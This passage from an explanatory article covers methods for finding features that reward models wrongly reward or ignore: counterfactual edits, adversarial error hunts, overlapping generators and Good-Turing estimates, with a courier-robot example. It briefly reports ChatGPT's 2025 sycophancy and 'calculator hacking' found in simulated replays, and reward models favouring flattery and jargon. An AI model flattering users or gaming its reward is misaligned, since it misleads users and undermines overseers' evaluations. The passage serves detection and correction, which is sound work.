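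More edits of the same types don't have this effect. On the other collection, edited data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, and above that ordinary data did better. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020) reports that edited examples had no advantage over a similar number of ordinary ones, and could make models less robust to difficult tests. Editing can also create new shortcuts. Editors often produced a contradiction by adding "not", and models trained on their edits did worse on sentences that contain "not" but contradict nothing, with 50% accuracy on one such test, compared with 58% after training on unedited data.

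For a reward model, the danger depends on how people judge the edited cases. If they rate single routes as good or bad, the mechanism that Joshi and He describe applies. For example, if Alice turns good routes into bad ones only by adding ice, the model could learn to ignore grass. If people instead compare a route with its own edited version, grass has the same value in both, so the comparison does not change the grass weight. A tie between two routes that differ in grass, however, pushes that weight towards zero.

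### Counterfactual answers for chatbots

Chatbot developers have adapted this technique to reward models, mostly using language models to make the edits. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) chose five features in advance: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to increase one feature at a time, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases overall, and in more than half of the cases on jargon and vagueness.

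The researchers then trained the reward models further on pairs in which the exaggerated answer lost. Afterward, the models still disagreed with the human majority in 32.5% of cases, even though the researchers had named these features and built training data for them. Some disagreement is inevitable because a majority of three people is unreliable.

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses edits to decide how much weight to give each training pair. Simple rules strip formatting, padding, tone or stock phrases from the preferred answer. If this changes the reward model's preference a lot, the pair counts for less at that point in training. On the hardest part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where the worse answer tends to have the more attractive style, accuracy rose from 41% to 50% for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 50% to 54% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing would give 50%,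 so the smaller model went from being misled by style to performing at chance.

DynaCF keeps any pair that its rules can't edit at full weight, so it treats a shortcut that no rule covers the same way as good evidence. The right weights also change as the model learns. Computing them only once, before training, led to lower overall accuracy than using no weights.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* goes further by targeting misleading features that nobody has named. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) asked a language model which qualities should decide between answers to a question, such as factual accuracy and relevance. The language model then rewrote answers to improve or worsen one quality at a time, which gave pairs with a known winner. To cover all other features, the researchers attached two answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is useful there, so the pair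 counts as a tie, and the reward model learns not to prefer one answer for its length, layout or any other property in which the two differ.

The method raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench from 81% under ordinary training to 88%. On reWordBench, which rewords the same cases without changing their meaning, accuracy rose from 60% to 73%, although the training data contained none of those rewordings. Accuracy did not improve on held-out comparisons from the original training collection, so a team that tested only on those would have missed the gains.

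One version of the reward model scored 66% on difficult chat questions, compared with 69% for an earlier method that also adds artificial pairs. Srivastava and colleagues also used their reward model to pick the best of several answers to harmful requests. Attacks succeeded 32% of the time when it picked from two answers and 39% when it picked from 32. With an ordinary reward model, the rate rose from 33% to 42%. The new training reduced the damage, but larger sets of answers still included more that the reward model wrongly preferred. The researchers acknowledge that their model may still reward entirely new types of misleading feature.

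The tie labels are correct only if the quality of both answers depends on the question. An answer that insults the user is worse than a polite one whatever the question was, but a tie label treats them as equal. Accuracy on safety cases rose from 77% to 87%, so the benchmark shows no sign of this problem there. But if the language model fails to name a quality that matters for every question, the original comparisons are the only evidence for it, and the ties weaken that evidence.

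### Features that the model ignores

Researchers tend to keep finding new biases in reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five strong reward models and found that they still had known problems with length, flattery and overconfidence. They also found two further problems: the models preferred the style of particular language models and were sensitive to the order of answers.

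Language models can help extend such a list. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to suggest why a reward model scored one of two answers higher, with no preset list of reasons. It tested each suggestion by adding the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the suggestion is right, the first score should rise and the second should fall. From 50 pairs, it identified six habits that one reward model seemed to favour, including padding, repeating details from the user's question and adding precise-looking ranges of uncertainty.

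Only 48% of the suggestions from the best version of the explainer passed both tests, compared with 36% from an untrained language model and 21% from a method with a fixed list of features. Plausible-sounding suggestions therefore need testing before anyone acts on them. He and colleagues then used the six habits to build new training pairs, which raised one reward model's score on a test of such exploits from 70% to 79%. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76%, so most of the gain came from more data.

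These tests can find features that wrongly affect the score, but they can't find features that are wrongly missing from it, which takes a judgement from outside the model. Alice's first reward model gave lava no weight, so adding lava to a route would have left the score unchanged, and the explainer's test would have rejected lava as a reason.

| Method | Who names the features | What happens to features nobody named |
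|---|---|---|
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Researchers | No correction |
| Liu and colleagues | Researchers, through editing rules | No correction |
| Srivastava and colleagues | A language model, which names good qualities | Ties teach the model to ignore them |
| He and colleagues | A language model, which explains scores | It can suggest them if they change the score |

### Paying people to find confident errors

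One source of outside judgements is people who try to find the model's errors. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost tried this in *Beat the Machine* (2011) with a classifier that kept advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contained hate speech, so if the classifier misses 5% of those pages, finding one miss takes about 20,000 random inspections. Asking people about the pages on which the classifier is least certain doesn't help much either, because the most dangerous errors are those it makes confidently.

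The researchers instead paid people to find web pages that the classifier got wrong. At first, participants had to wait up to several hours to learn whether they had succeeded, so the researchers made the classifier respond immediately. People then submitted harmless pages that it had flagged as hate speech, which were easy to find but not what the researchers wanted. Others sent random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. In the final version, the researchers asked for one type of error at a time and had trusted reviewers check the submissions. They paid up to 50 cents for an error, in proportion to the classifier's confidence.

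In this version, the classifier had misclassified 27% of the submitted pages. The usual check, which samples pages evenly across levels of confidence, found errors in 9% of the pages. For a second classifier, which looked for adult content, the figures were 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that participants found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless.

The errors also followed regular patterns that a new classifier could learn, which suggests that participants had found whole areas that the original classifier got wrong. A classifier trained on these errors did poorly on errors from the usual check, and vice versa. A team that runs only one of these searches can expect to miss much of what the other would find.

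Participants could search the entire web, so nobody had to decide in advance what a page might contain. Alice could ask couriers to photograph places where they think the robot would choose badly. Her reward model would predict which route people prefer, and a panel would check the prediction by judging which route people actually prefer. If the prediction was wrong, the courier would be paid more the more confident the model had been. If the success rate were again 27%, finding each error would take about four panel checks.

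People need some idea of what the model predicts before they can look for cases it gets wrong. In *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models*, an algorithm learns simple rules that approximate the model's confident predictions, and workers try to find exceptions. Alice's rule might be "with no grass, ice or lava, the shorter route is better". A courier who reads it may well think of stairs, a school gate at three o'clock or a guide dog. Organisers can also open the search to the public. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification* describes a 2020 challenge that rewarded people for finding images that leading classifiers got wrong.

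### Using more than one generator

A second generator helps if it varies features that the first one doesn't. Kaushik and colleagues had two workers edit each film review and found that their edits overlapped by only about a quarter. Paying a second editor may therefore add more variety than asking the first for more edits.

The overlap between two generators also gives a rough estimate of how many kinds of failure both have missed. Suppose Alice's simulator reveals 20 kinds and a language model that writes scenarios reveals 15, 10 of which the simulator also revealed. The language model found half of the simulator's 20 kinds. If it finds about half of all kinds, there are about 30 in total. The two generators have found 25 of them, so both have missed about 5.

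This estimate assumes that the generators work independently and that all kinds are about equally easy to find. Two language models that learned from similar web pages will tend to propose the same failures. If they find 20 and 15 kinds with 14 in common, the same calculation gives a total of about 21, which is the number they have found between them. Alice would conclude that nothing is missing, but the models may share gaps. A simulator, a language model and a file of accident reports have less in common, though all three could still omit guide dogs.

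Alice can also ask a language model directly for missing factors. She might ask what could make people prefer one of two routes with the same length and surface, and get 40 suggestions, such as noise at night, narrow pavements or a crowd outside a school. For each suggestion, people then judge ten pairs of routes that differ only in that factor. The factor passes if at least nine of the ten answers agree. A factor that doesn't matter would pass only 2% of the time, so Alice should expect about one false alarm among the 40. By Bradley and Terry's formula, a factor worth 3 points would pass 92% of the time, and one worth 1 point only 20%.

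The whole test takes 400 judgements. It can find features that the reward model ignores, because people supply the answers. But it may overstate how much a feature matters. If two routes differ only in a crowd outside a school, the comparison draws attention to the crowd, and people may care about it more on a screen than they would on the street. Alice should treat a positive result as a reason to look for real cases, and estimate the weight from those.

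### Reading logs without a filter

Filtering the logs saves a lot of money on features that Alice already knows about, but her filter for temperature and wheel slip will never flag a trip because of a guide dog. To find such features, somebody has to look at trips that no filter selected and answer an open question, such as "Is anything wrong here?", that allows unexpected answers. "Which route is better?" only lets them choose between two options that the robot considered.

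OpenAI found ChatGPT's sycophancy this way in April 2025, by monitoring early use and user feedback after its planned tests had missed it. Generated tests can also understate a failure they do produce, as OpenAI's simulated replays did with calculator hacking.

ChatGPT's problem was easy to see because it affected many conversations. Rarer problems take longer to find by random sampling. If Alice's team reviews 50 random trips a week, it needs about six weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects one trip in 100, and more than a year for one that affects one trip in 1,000. Complaints and accident reports can speed this up because anyone who meets the robot can flag a problem, but they cover only the problems that people notice and bother to report.

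Unexpected agreement between people about logged trips can also reveal a missing feature. Alice picks 100 pairs of logged routes that her reward model scores as equal and asks five people which route in each pair they prefer. If the scores are right, people have no reason to agree, and all five will choose the same route in about six pairs by chance. If they do so in 20, the reward model is missing something. Alice first refits the weights of her existing features, in case one of the weights was wrong. If people still agree on pairs that the refitted model scores as equal, she can look at what the preferred routes have in common. The same test on simulated routes would find only features that the simulator varies.

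### Estimating how many failures are still unseen

None of these searches can prove that nothing is left to find. But Alice can estimate how often new kinds of failure will turn up, with a method named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing. She sorts her logged failures into kinds and counts the kinds that occurred exactly once. The estimate is

chance that the next failure is of an unseen kind ≈ kinds seen once / total failures

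If she has logged 2,000 failures, and 40 of them are the only example of their kind, the estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is 40/2,000, or 2%. This works because a failure picked at random from the log has a 2% chance of being of a kind that doesn't appear among the other 1,999, and the next failure is in much the same position.

If another 25 kinds occurred exactly twice, the estimate's standard error is about half a percentage point, by a standard approximation. Alice can also turn the 2% into a daily rate. If her fleet makes 50,000 trips a day and one in 1,000 fails, about one of the 50 daily failures will be of a kind that nobody has seen.

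This calculation estimates how often unseen kinds of failure will occur, but not how many kinds there are or how bad they will be. Alice can partly address this by repeating the calculation for serious failures alone. If 12 of 100 serious failures are each the only example of their kind, about 12% of future serious failures will be of a new kind, which is much more worrying than 2%.

The estimate also depends on how she sorts and counts failures. If she groups the 40 unusual failures under "other", no kind has occurred only once and the estimate drops to zero, so she should set the sorting rules before she counts. A single storm can cause 30 failures of a new kind, and counting each one makes that kind look common. Counting each kind at most once a day reduces this problem. Logs from July also can't support an estimate for January, just as they couldn't for ice.

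The greatest mistake would be to calculate the estimate from failures in proposed scenarios. Suppose Alice's simulator produces 2,000 failures, and only two of them are one of a kind. The estimate is then 0.1%, twenty times lower than the one from her logs. But this is the share of the next failures that will be of a new kind if she keeps using this simulator and this way of choosing maps. The robot can still meet fog, stairs and guide dogs as often as before. Alice can instead conclude from the figure that more searching in this simulator will reveal little, and that she should change what it can vary.

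To measure the gap, Alice can check which of the 2,000 failures in her logs the simulator could have produced. If it can't represent the cause of 300 of them, no search in that simulator could have found those 300, which are 15% of her logged failures. She can then sort them by cause to decide what to add to the simulator first.
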